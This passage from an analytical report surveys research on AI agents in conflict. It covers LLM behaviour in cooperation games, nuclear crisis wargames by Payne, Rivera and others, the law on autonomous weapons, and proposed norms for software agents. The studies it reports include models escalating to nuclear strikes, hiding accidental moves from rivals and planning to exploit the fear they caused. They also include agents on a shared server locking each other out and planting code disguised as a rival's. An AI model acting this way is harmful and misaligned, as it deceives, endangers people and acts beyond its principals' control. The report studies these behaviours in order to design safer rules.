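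| Coordination | 180 | both want to match and cannot talk | 80% | 91% | 81% | 89% |
| No conflict | 28 | nothing, included as a check | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner helped less than one might expect. In the assurance game, which has no such temptation, the models reached mutual cooperation in only 57 per cent of stories. The models also differed in which games they failed. Gemini 3 Flash usually took the selfish option when that benefited it, and usually cooperated when cooperation could be best for it. GPT-5.2 cooperated less in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma, a pattern that greed cannot explain but caution could.

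Many of the stories concern business, elections or medicine, where the safe option may look like responsible advice, so this caution need not come from fear of an attack. The two results of 47 per cent in the table also have different causes. In the battle of the sexes, two agents that would both benefit from agreeing can fail to do so without any hostility, because each picks its own preferred option.

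The models did much better in chicken, which fits the earlier argument that a bad enough fight can deter both sides. But promises made collisions more common. When the researchers told six models that the parties had exchanged non-binding messages, the share of games in which neither side yielded rose from 6 to 26 per cent, and with binding contracts it rose to 38 per cent. A model often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the two collided if both did this.

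A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side worked best. Across all the games, it raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62 to about 93 per cent. The mediator was only extra text in the prompt, so the result shows that models follow a neutral adviser's recommendation when the prompt describes the adviser as trustworthy. In a real dispute, both sides would first have to agree on whom to trust.

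### How much depends on the wording

Models can play the same game very differently when its description changes. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91 per cent of the time. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average. In the coordination game, shuffling the order of the options lowered success by a similar amount, because some models had been matching each other by picking the first option.

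Chupilkin's prompt was almost as bare as those stripped-down games and labelled the options "ATTACK" and "DO_NOTHING", so his war rates probably overstate how often the same models would attack in a more detailed setting. The comparisons between his versions of the game are more reliable than the rates, because adding a third agent or a known end raised the war rate for every model. Chupilkin also cautions against treating the results as evidence of how states would behave.

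Models may seem more cooperative than they are when they are tested with copies of themselves. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 6 points on average, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss. In each of Anthropic's episodes, all three agents were also copies of the same model, so the Mythos 5 agents that made peace were dealing with others just as ready to apologise. If a Mythos 5 agent restored access to a Sonnet 4.6 agent, the Sonnet agent might lock it out.

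## What AI models do when they command forces in simulated crises

Anthropic's agents fought each other with passwords and malicious code. Other researchers have put AI models in command of armies and nuclear missiles in simulated crises to see whether the models escalate.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

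Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose its actual move, so it could bluff. It had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and a limited nuclear strike to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more forceful option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

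Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that move with another up to three steps more forceful. The model that had made the original move was told about the accident, but its rival was not.

### How often the models went nuclear

In every game, at least one side raised the possibility of using nuclear weapons. At least one side reached the level Payne calls tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, and the level of threatening the other's cities in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of its game against itself.

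| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These figures overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Two of the options above the tactical level are threats, so a side could count as having reached that level without firing a nuclear weapon. The figures also include accidents, which twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war, and it did so once.

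Nuclear use was also much rarer per turn than per game. Excluding the last turn of each game, 28 of the models' about 600 moves were at the tactical nuclear level or above.

Only one game, between two copies of GPT-5.2, stayed below the tactical level. Over 40 turns of a dispute about alliances, it went no further than statements that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

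The opposing model de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats or strikes. For moves at the tactical level or above, Payne puts the rate at 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred these models. But he does not report how often they de-escalated after conventional moves, so it is hard to tell whether the nuclear threats made any difference.

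Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

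The scoring offers a simpler explanation. A side that conceded would usually lose territory and gain nothing for ending the crisis. A model could propose a ceasefire, but the two sides had no way to end the game by agreeing to divide the territory. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether these models would accept the kind of settlement that Fearon describes.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

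Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached the tactical level only once. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached the tactical level in all of them. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

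In another game, GPT-5.2 predicted that its government would be overthrown if it lost. It had mostly shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned them into an attack on cities.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that a deadline can overcome it. He accepts that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. Ordinary incentives could also explain much of the change under a deadline, as in Chupilkin's games with a known end. The scenarios with deadlines tended to have higher stakes, so Payne acknowledges he cannot fully separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have thought it far more restrained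 than it was.

### Older models, human experts and a newer test

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already found escalation in older models. In each run, eight copies of one model each controlled a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that included trade talks, disarmament, invasion and nuclear attack. Some runs began with no prior incident, and others began just after one country had invaded or hacked another.

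With all five models, the countries built up their armed forces, even when no one had attacked. Violent actions, including nuclear ones, were rarer. In the runs with no initial incident, they made up none of GPT-4's choices, about 2 per cent of GPT-3.5's and about 3 per cent of Llama 2's, but nearly 13 per cent of those made by a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions. Rivera and colleagues also found sudden jumps in escalation that they could not easily predict.

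Payne's models used nuclear weapons more readily than those in the earlier simulation, but this does not show that newer models are more warlike. His game had two rivals and a winner, while the countries in the earlier simulation had many peaceful options and no contest to win.

Neither simulation included human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. An American aircraft carrier near Taiwan faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats, and the players had to decide what its crew was allowed to do and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second half, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

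The players could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to tell the crew to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Payne describes these models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, a stronger claim than the mixed results support.

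The models were poor at imitating particular kinds of people. Telling them that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their choices.

A much larger test suggests that AI models vary in how warlike they are. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models, including GPT-5.2, to advise real countries in 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

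Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. But if two leaders each had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon every turn, the chance that at least one of them would do so within 20 turns would be about 54 per cent.

### Pre-emption, retaliation or gain

The models' written reasoning gives some evidence of whether they thought they were defending themselves. In one of Rivera and colleagues' simulations, GPT-3.5 was running a country called Red when its neighbour Purple acquired nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack to remove the threat and to establish Red's "dominance in the region", giving a preventive reason and an ambitious one in the same sentence.

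Payne's clearest test of self-defence was a scenario in which each leader learned that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn because it thought its chance to strike first was running out. Claude noticed significant gaps in its intelligence reports and opened by returning its forces to their original positions. Later, it suggested that both sides might be caught in a security dilemma, and it de-escalated.

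Recognising the danger did not always lead to restraint. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral. It then ordered multiple nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would encourage rivals around the world.

Retaliation and pre-emption could also be hard to tell apart. When GPT-5.2 ordered its strikes to save its government, it called them a "matching move", but they were meant to match a nuclear attack that it expected from Gemini and that had not yet happened.

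In every game between a rising power and a declining one, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance of power shifted. The scenarios described the balance as shifting. Payne does not count how many attacks were defensive and how many were for gain, which would be difficult because the models often gave several reasons at once. Their stated reasons also may not be what produced their choices.

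Accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, provide better evidence that defensive reasoning can go wrong. The models had information about which of their own moves were accidental, and the prompts encouraged them to consider disclosing it, but none ever did. Some planned to exploit the fear an accident caused. Their rivals treated accidents as deliberate aggression.

Orders to protect one's own side may also make a model quicker to shoot. Lamparth and colleagues compared games with and without three instructions from the president: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order of importance. With the instructions, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. Each game included all three instructions or none, so the comparison cannot show which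 one had this effect, but the order to avoid escalation did not outweigh the others.

Jensen and colleagues similarly found that three of their eight models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons more often when given extra text describing a danger to the country's survival. That text also mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response, so the suggestion, as well as the danger, may have contributed to the increase.

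### People commanding automated forces

In real armies, people would probably still decide how much freedom to give the machines. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which human players changed how much their systems could do on their own in order to show resolve.

Giving up the power to stop an attack resembles throwing out the steering wheel in the game of chicken. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But a player who gives up that control also can't stop an attack launched by mistake. In the RAND wargame, the speed of the automated systems caused escalation that the players had not intended, as in the "flash war" that Scharre fears.

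Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. They call their study exploratory, and a single wargame cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

### Why the simulations may mislead

Payne's scenarios push the players towards force. They reward the more forceful side and include warnings to leaders that backing down will make their allies desert them, or that failing to strike first means certain destruction. Payne replies that the models played very differently under the same prompts, and that each kept its own style whichever country it led. This is good evidence that the prompts did not dictate every move, but the scenarios could still account for what all three models did alike, such as never conceding.

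Rivera and colleagues gave their countries conflicting goals, which also makes conflict more likely. They reply that a government using such a system would give it goals and a history too. But they warn that their results depend on the wording of the prompts and do not predict how a model would behave in a real crisis.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an article on Payne's study, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between AI models show how models behave but very little about how people would. Payne largely agrees and wants researchers to check the models against known patterns of human reasoning before using them to study crises. The objection matters less for research on artificial agents, where the models' own behavior is the subject. But it undermines claims that AI is more aggressive than people, which Lamparth and colleagues' comparison only partly supports.

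Panda and Reddie also think the models' training texts explain much of the escalation. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation but said it needed testing. Even if this explanation is right, the behaviour could still be harmful, because a model advising a real government would have learned from the same texts.

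The models had nothing at stake in these games, and no one died from their decisions. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling their models that their decisions would have real consequences and by not mentioning the simulation. Human players also know that nobody will die, though Payne suggests that they still feel a fear of nuclear war that a model may lack.

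## What this means for the law and design of autonomous weapons

The models in the crisis simulations could fire at any time. A real government that arms a machine must decide beforehand when the machine may fire, and the law limits that decision. Lawyers developed the law of self-defence with people in mind, and they apply different tests to a state resisting an attack, a military unit protecting itself and a person whose life is in danger. An autonomous weapon may act for a state or serve in a unit, but the law treats it as equipment, which has no life to defend.

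### When a state may use force

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, the law professor Roscini (2026) reviews the tests a defending government must meet and asks whether AI could help apply them.

A state may use force in self-defence only if there has been an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that force counts as an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious. The United States takes the broader view that any illegal use of force is enough. If one state's border gun shot out a neighbouring state's camera, the neighbour would probably have no right to use force in return under the court's test, but might under the American one.

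A state may resist an attack that is under way. If the attack is over and no other is expected, a response is an illegal reprisal. Lawyers disagree about attacks that have not begun. Several accept a first strike against an imminent attack, but Roscini says if the law allows this at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else. He finds no basis in the UN Charter or in state practice for striking at a merely possible attack.

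The law therefore allows at most some pre-emptive attacks, and forbids preventive ones. A southern government that bombed the north's guard factory would break the law. The ban discourages the south from attacking, but doesn't make the north's promises any more believable.

Force must also be necessary, meaning that negotiation, sanctions or other peaceful measures would not stop the attack. A state does not have to try these first if it can reasonably expect them to fail. The court found that American action against Nicaragua failed this test because it came months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the offensive that Nicaragua had allegedly supported. A state must stop using force if the UN Security Council takes measures that protect it effectively.

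Lawyers interpret the last test, proportionality, in two ways. Some compare the size of the response with the size of the attack. Most compare the response with what it takes to stop the attack, so a defender may answer a series of small raids with one much larger attack if nothing less would end them. Even on this view, a very large response suggests that the aim was punishment. In 2003 the court held that the United States had not acted proportionately when it destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft in response to a mine that had damaged one American warship and killed nobody.

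Neither reading guarantees that an exchange of fire will die out. If two guards must each return 1.2 times the force they received to silence the other, each reply might be lawful on its own, but the exchange would still grow.

### What a patrol or a soldier may do

Commanders under fire cannot wait for legal advice from the capital, so the American military's 2005 standing rules of engagement give them a right and a duty to defend their units against a "hostile act" or "demonstrated hostile intent". A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has chosen to protect. The term also covers force that directly obstructs a unit's mission, so its definition closely matches the one this report uses for machine self-defence.

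Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. The commander judges it from the facts known at the time, and under these rules "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. If there is time, the unit should warn the other side and let it withdraw. An automatic gun would have to infer intent from signs such as a turning barrel or a change of course. The guards in the fear model shot because of their estimate of intent, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misjudged the intent of an airliner.

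Soldiers may also use force to protect their own lives, but machines have no such right. Anyone who uses force to save a machine must therefore rely on the state's or the unit's right to defend itself, or on the rules for protecting property, which usually allow much less force than the rules for protecting life. If an armed uncrewed boat is shielding a crewed ship, protecting the sailors is a strong reason to fire. If the boat is alone, only the boat and whatever it was guarding are at risk.

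### Whether machines could start an armed conflict

Two uncrewed boats could start an armed conflict between their states by using force against each other, since the ICRC's definition has no minimum death toll. But the force must be hostile rather than a mistake, and a machine has no intentions, so lawyers would probably have to examine its orders and programming instead.

On that approach, return fire could be easier to classify as a hostile act of state than the shot that provoked it. If a wiring fault fires the northern gun, no one in the north meant to use force. The southern gun then returns fire because its government set it to do so, and it works as intended. The south could argue that it was also mistaken, because it would not have fired if it had known that the northern gun had malfunctioned. No international court seems to have decided such a case.

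It is also unclear whether an accident gives its victim a right of self-defence. In the 2003 case, the court noted that a missile which hit an American-flagged tanker could not have been aimed at that ship, because whoever fired it had only set it to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. The court treated this as a reason to doubt that the United States had suffered an armed attack. If judges applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, a government could escape responsibility for starting a fight by letting the software choose the target.

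The classification matters because, during an armed conflict, humanitarian law lets each side attack the other's soldiers and military equipment without waiting for a hostile act. A gun that switched itself to wartime rules after the first exchange of fire would start firing at targets that had committed no hostile act. A government can avoid this by letting only people decide that an armed conflict has begun.

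### Letting AI authorise an early strike

Some lawyers think AI could justify relaxing the rule on imminence. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, argue that AI systems with physical bodies should be able to authorise self-defence against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They call such a strike "pre-emptive", though in the terms used here it is preventive. In their view, AI would change when force becomes the last resort, because a system that had worked through every possible move might establish long in advance that nothing else would prevent an attack. They think it could also protect civilians better by taking the aftermath of a war into account.

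Roscini gives the example of an AI system that analyses a head of state's psychology, past conduct and weapons, and predicts that he will eventually invade a neighbour. Grimal and Pollard's reasoning would allow the neighbour to remove him first. The argument has some force, since a small early strike might kill fewer people than the war it prevented, and a state's position may worsen if it has to wait.

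Roscini replies that this confuses a forecast with knowledge. A political crisis, unlike the games a chess program plays, isn't limited to two players and fixed rules. Even if the attack were certain, a distant date would leave more time for peaceful measures and so make force harder to justify as necessary.

Rare events are also difficult to forecast. Suppose 1 crisis in 100 would end in an attack, and an AI system predicts 95 per cent of those attacks but wrongly predicts an attack in 5 per cent of the other crises. In 10,000 crises it would give 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. If a government struck after every warning, 84 per cent of its strikes would hit a state that was not going to attack. These figures are invented, and a real system would probably be less accurate, because relatively few armed attacks have occurred since 1945 and they differ too much to make good training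 data.

A legal right to strike early would also change the behaviour the system is meant to predict. If a rival knew that its neighbour's software could lawfully order an early strike, it would have more reason to attack first. If both sides had such software, fear could spread as it did among the guards with hidden tastes for striking.

Roscini sees more promise in AI as an adviser. It could simulate the effects of different responses, estimate the harm to civilians and the environment, and react quickly to a cyberattack. But he doubts that programmers can turn ideas such as "reasonable" and "excessive" into code. He recalls that in 1962 an officer on a Soviet submarine refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges were exploding nearby, because he was not convinced that a war had started. An enemy might also fool an AI system with forged data. Israel's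 Lavender system, which rates how likely people are to belong to Palestinian armed groups, apparently gave false positives in 10 per cent of cases during testing.

He concludes that a person must still be able to stop an AI system that decides to use force. The law also gives reasons to pause. Before firing back, a victim should normally demand that the attacker stop, and it must stop using force itself if the Security Council's measures are working. But being able to interrupt a gun that fires every second is of little use, so his condition would in practice require slower weapons. His doubts about code apply less to a gun that only shoots down incoming shells, because its task is a problem of physics and a mistaken interception over the defender's own territory may harm nobody.

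### How American policy treats defensive weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the country's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not ban them. Designers must allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, it must stop or ask an operator before it continues. Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

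Many defensive weapons do not need this senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships by intercepting attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. A weapon counts as supervised if its operators can end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both exemptions apply only to weapons that target materiel (military equipment), and these weapons must still pass legal review and testing.

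The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader in one respect, because its text is not limited to local defence against fast or massed attacks. A gun that protects an uncrewed boat can therefore be exempt from senior review in more situations than a gun that protects a crewed one. A patrol boat also counts as materiel whether or not it has a crew, so the exemption, read literally, could cover a weapon that killed the people on one boat to protect an uncrewed one.

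The directive requires tests against opponents who adapt, and analysis of unexpected behaviour. But as Altmann and Sauer pointed out, such tests cannot include a rival's real software, so a weapon could pass them and still interact unstably with the rival's weapon.

The directive's current text may soon be out of date. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report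 incidents involving autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon is trying to adopt these weapons faster, and oversight may not keep pace. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to begin operating by October 2027. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, a weapon's owners might not learn that it had begun to react badly to a neighbour's weapon.

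### Software agents that protect themselves

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the agents that Kott proposed for defending military networks. A NATO research group that included Kott has produced a design for them. Each agent would have to protect itself as well as the computer, because hostile software would try to destroy the agent first.

The agent could delete or quarantine programs without approval, but only within its rules of engagement and on the computer where it was running. The group accepted that the agent might damage that computer by mistake. Commanders would have to weigh this risk against what the enemy could do if the agent did not act.

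Keeping the agent to its own computer prevents the misdirected counterattacks that Snowden feared from MonsterMind, but it also lets an attacker keep trying from outside without suffering any damage. The limit also depends on everyone agreeing whose computer it is. Anthropic's three agents fought on a single shared machine, so a rule against acting on other machines would not have stopped them.

### The talks in Geneva

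Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules would be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups urged the conference to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

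The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported a call for negotiations the month before. But the talks work by consensus, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* says that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. It also says that delegates replaced "negotiate" with "develop" after some of them objected.

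Even the treaty that campaigners want might do little about fights between machines. The ICRC proposes to ban unpredictable weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that fires only at other machines does not target people, so the ban would cover it only if it counted as "unpredictable". A diplomat could argue that a gun is unpredictable if its behaviour depends on a neighbour's secret software, even if it passed every test when tested alone.

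### What designers could build in

A government can give its weapons stricter rules than the law requires. It could forbid them to fire on suspicion alone, so a turning gun barrel or an odd course would not be enough. This would prevent first shots caused by false alarms and by fear, but the opening shot of a real attack could destroy the weapon before it was allowed to fire.

It is usually better to risk losing an empty boat than to risk starting a conflict by firing on suspicion. Suppose the boat is worth 5 and wrongly firing on a neighbour leads to fighting that does 500 worth of harm. The boat should then fire on suspicion only if the chance of an attack is above 500/505, or 99 per cent. If it carried a crew whose deaths would count as another 500, the threshold would fall to about 50 per cent. The usual permission to fire on hostile intent therefore makes more sense for ships with people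 aboard.

The calculation works only if the designers value the boat at its replacement price and accept its loss. The boat would then avoid killing people to save itself, but rivals might destroy or capture boats more often, as studies of drone losses suggest. The owner would need to keep secrets off the boat and have other ways to respond, such as a protest, sanctions or a later decision by people to use force.

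When a weapon returns fire, its replies could be weaker than the attack. This helps to keep the product of the two sides' reactions below 1, as Richardson's stability condition requires. Designers should leave a margin for sensor errors. If a boat overestimates incoming force by 20 per cent, a reply intended to be 0.8 times as strong as the attack will be 0.96 times as strong, while one intended to be 0.6 times as strong will be only 0.72 times. Weak replies may fail to stop a determined attacker, even when the law would permit a reply strong enough to succeed.

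Making autonomous weapons wait before they widen a fight would keep larger arsenals out of a small exchange. For example, an autonomous boat could fire back immediately at the gun shooting at it, but wait ten minutes before attacking anything else or calling in other units. However, the attacker could use those minutes to sink another boat. Interceptors that only shoot down incoming missiles need no such delay.

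The government could go further and require a person to approve heavier weapons or new targets. That would catch many errors that a timer would let through, but an enemy could jam the radio link. Jamming could then start a war if the boat treated silence as permission. Treating silence as refusal would let the enemy disarm the boat by jamming it, which is worse in a real attack but far safer after a mistake. Roscini also warns that people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, so the operator needs to see the evidence for an attack as well as the system's conclusion.

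Visibly defensive equipment, such as a short-range gun on a fixed mount, can reassure a neighbour before any of these rules apply. But a boat armed this way cannot chase an attacker, and an enemy with a longer-range weapon can sink it from a safe distance.

### Two patrol boats

A hypothetical encounter shows how these choices combine. Two uncrewed patrol boats, one northern and one southern, meet at night in disputed waters. They take turns firing, with two seconds between bursts, and a boat sinks once it has taken 60 units of force.

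Under the quick rules, a boat fires a burst of 10 if it estimates the chance of an attack at above 50 per cent. It returns fire with 1.5 times the force it received, and if a single burst of 30 or more hits it, it launches missiles and calls in the guns on shore. Under the slow rules, a boat fires only after the other side has fired, responds with 0.6 times the force it received, and needs a person's approval for anything more.

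The table shows what happens when both boats follow the same rules, except in the last row. There, the northern boat has orders to attack with bursts of 20 regardless of any return fire, so only the southern boat follows the rules.

| What happens first | Quick rules | Slow rules |
|---|---|---|
| A fault turns the northern gun towards the southern boat, which puts the chance of attack at 60% | south fires; missiles 8 seconds later | nobody fires |
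| The northern gun fires a burst of 10 by accident | missiles 8 seconds later | firing dies out at a total of 25; both boats survive |
| The north attacks deliberately | northern boat sinks after 6 seconds | southern boat sinks after 8 seconds |

With quick rules, the south fires its first burst without having been attacked. Its government could claim it saw hostile intent, but the missiles would be much harder to defend in court, since the boat that launched them had only been damaged and nobody had died.

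The slow rules fail only in a real attack, when the south loses one boat. If losing a boat counts as a loss of 5 and a missile exchange as a loss of 500, the quick rules are better only if there are more than about 100 real attacks for every accident. The slow rules might invite more attacks, but a government that kept losing boats would have days to decide whether to send stronger forces.

The boats may also follow different rules. Suppose the southern boat is slow, the northern one is quick, and the northern gun fires its accidental burst of 10. Each northern burst is then 0.9 times the size of the previous one, because the south replies at 0.6 times the burst it receives and the north at 1.5 times. No burst reaches 30, so neither side launches missiles. The southern boat still sinks after 32 seconds, when the ninth northern burst hits it, while the northern boat survives with about 34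 units of damage. The south's restraint spares both countries a missile exchange, but only the south loses a boat.

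## What norms agents should follow when threatened

The southern patrol boat sank because it followed a cautious rule and its neighbour did not. Software agents that share a computer or a market run the same risk, but they usually lose less by being cautious, since an owner with a backup can restore a deleted program in minutes. They have no navy to support them and no treaty to follow. Their rules come from the developers who train them, the operators who run them, and the platforms (shared computers, marketplaces and networks) where they interact.

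### What developers tell their agents now

Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models distinguish a model's principals, those it works for, from everyone else it deals with. An agent negotiating for another person is not a principal. Claude should be courteous to such an agent if it is courteous in return, but need not follow its instructions and may treat it with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial. When Claude gives part of a job to other copies of itself, it should treat what they send back as information, not as orders. OpenAI (2025) gives more general advice on limiting the damage from a model's errors, including controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. Shutting down a stranger's program to finish a task would probably conflict with that advice.

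A norm of returning courtesy for courtesy resembles tit for tat, and it has the same weakness when an agent misreads the other's last move. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents and one server, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although all three had innocent instructions. Allowing agents to be suspicious once hostility is clear does little good if they mistakenly reach that conclusion within minutes. More specific norms would have to make agents slower to judge others hostile or make acting on that judgement less harmful.

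### Norms for the first few minutes

The simplest norm is to ask before assuming hostility, which prevents conflicts that begin with a mistake about motives. Suppose an agent's program vanishes from a shared computer, and that out of 100 such events, 60 are faults or maintenance, 35 are caused by agents with conflicting instructions, and 5 are attacks. An agent that retaliates at once would be responding to an attack that never happened 95 times in 100. An agent that leaves a message and waits five minutes could settle many of the 35 clashes, though it would also give each real attacker five more minutes.

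When an agent asks an apparent attacker for an explanation, a real attacker can claim a misunderstanding and continue the attack. The agent should therefore set a deadline for an answer and lock its own files while it waits. Outsiders can seldom see whether an agent asked before acting, so enforcement depends on the developer, who can train the agent to ask, and on the operator, who can read the logs.

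If asking fails, the agent could stop and call a human. This breaks the chain of automatic replies and brings in someone who may be able to see both agents' instructions. Operators can enforce this by withholding the permissions an agent would need to take forceful action on its own. But an agent that stops loses to one that doesn't, so the platform should freeze the disputed file or program for both. A dishonest seller could exploit this by starting a dispute with a competitor's agent every morning to get the competitor's listings frozen. Reviewers' time is also limited. If 1,000 agents each raise one false alarm a week and each takes ten minutes to check, the checking occupies about four people full time.

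A rule that agents may take only reversible measures would reduce the harm from mistakes, though it would not prevent them. It would also weaken the motive for striking first, because an agent whose rival can at worst lock it out for an hour has less reason to lock the rival out now, just as armour made the border guards more patient. The platform can enforce much of this without trusting any agent, by keeping deleted files for a week and reserving one account for restoring access that only people can use.

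Some harm is permanent even when nothing is destroyed. A trading agent locked out for ten minutes during a price crash cannot go back and make the trades it missed, and nobody can undo the copying of a trade secret. An agent in the middle of a dispute is also a poor judge of what is reversible, so its operator should list the permitted measures beforehand.

### Norms that need an institution

Some of the agents in the server experiment planted code that seemed to come from a rival. A norm that agents identify themselves and their principals would make it harder to provoke retaliation against the wrong party. Agents can identify themselves with digital signatures, which secure websites already use. An operator gives its agent a secret key, which the agent uses to sign its messages and programs, and anyone can check the signature against a public register. The platform enforces the norm by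 refusing to run unsigned programs.

A signature shows who is responsible for an agent but not what the agent intends, and anyone who steals the key can sign too. Naming the principal can also cause harm. For example, a seller's agent that learned it was dealing with a hospital short of a drug could raise the price. Keeping the principal's name sealed in the register unless someone makes a credible complaint could prevent this.

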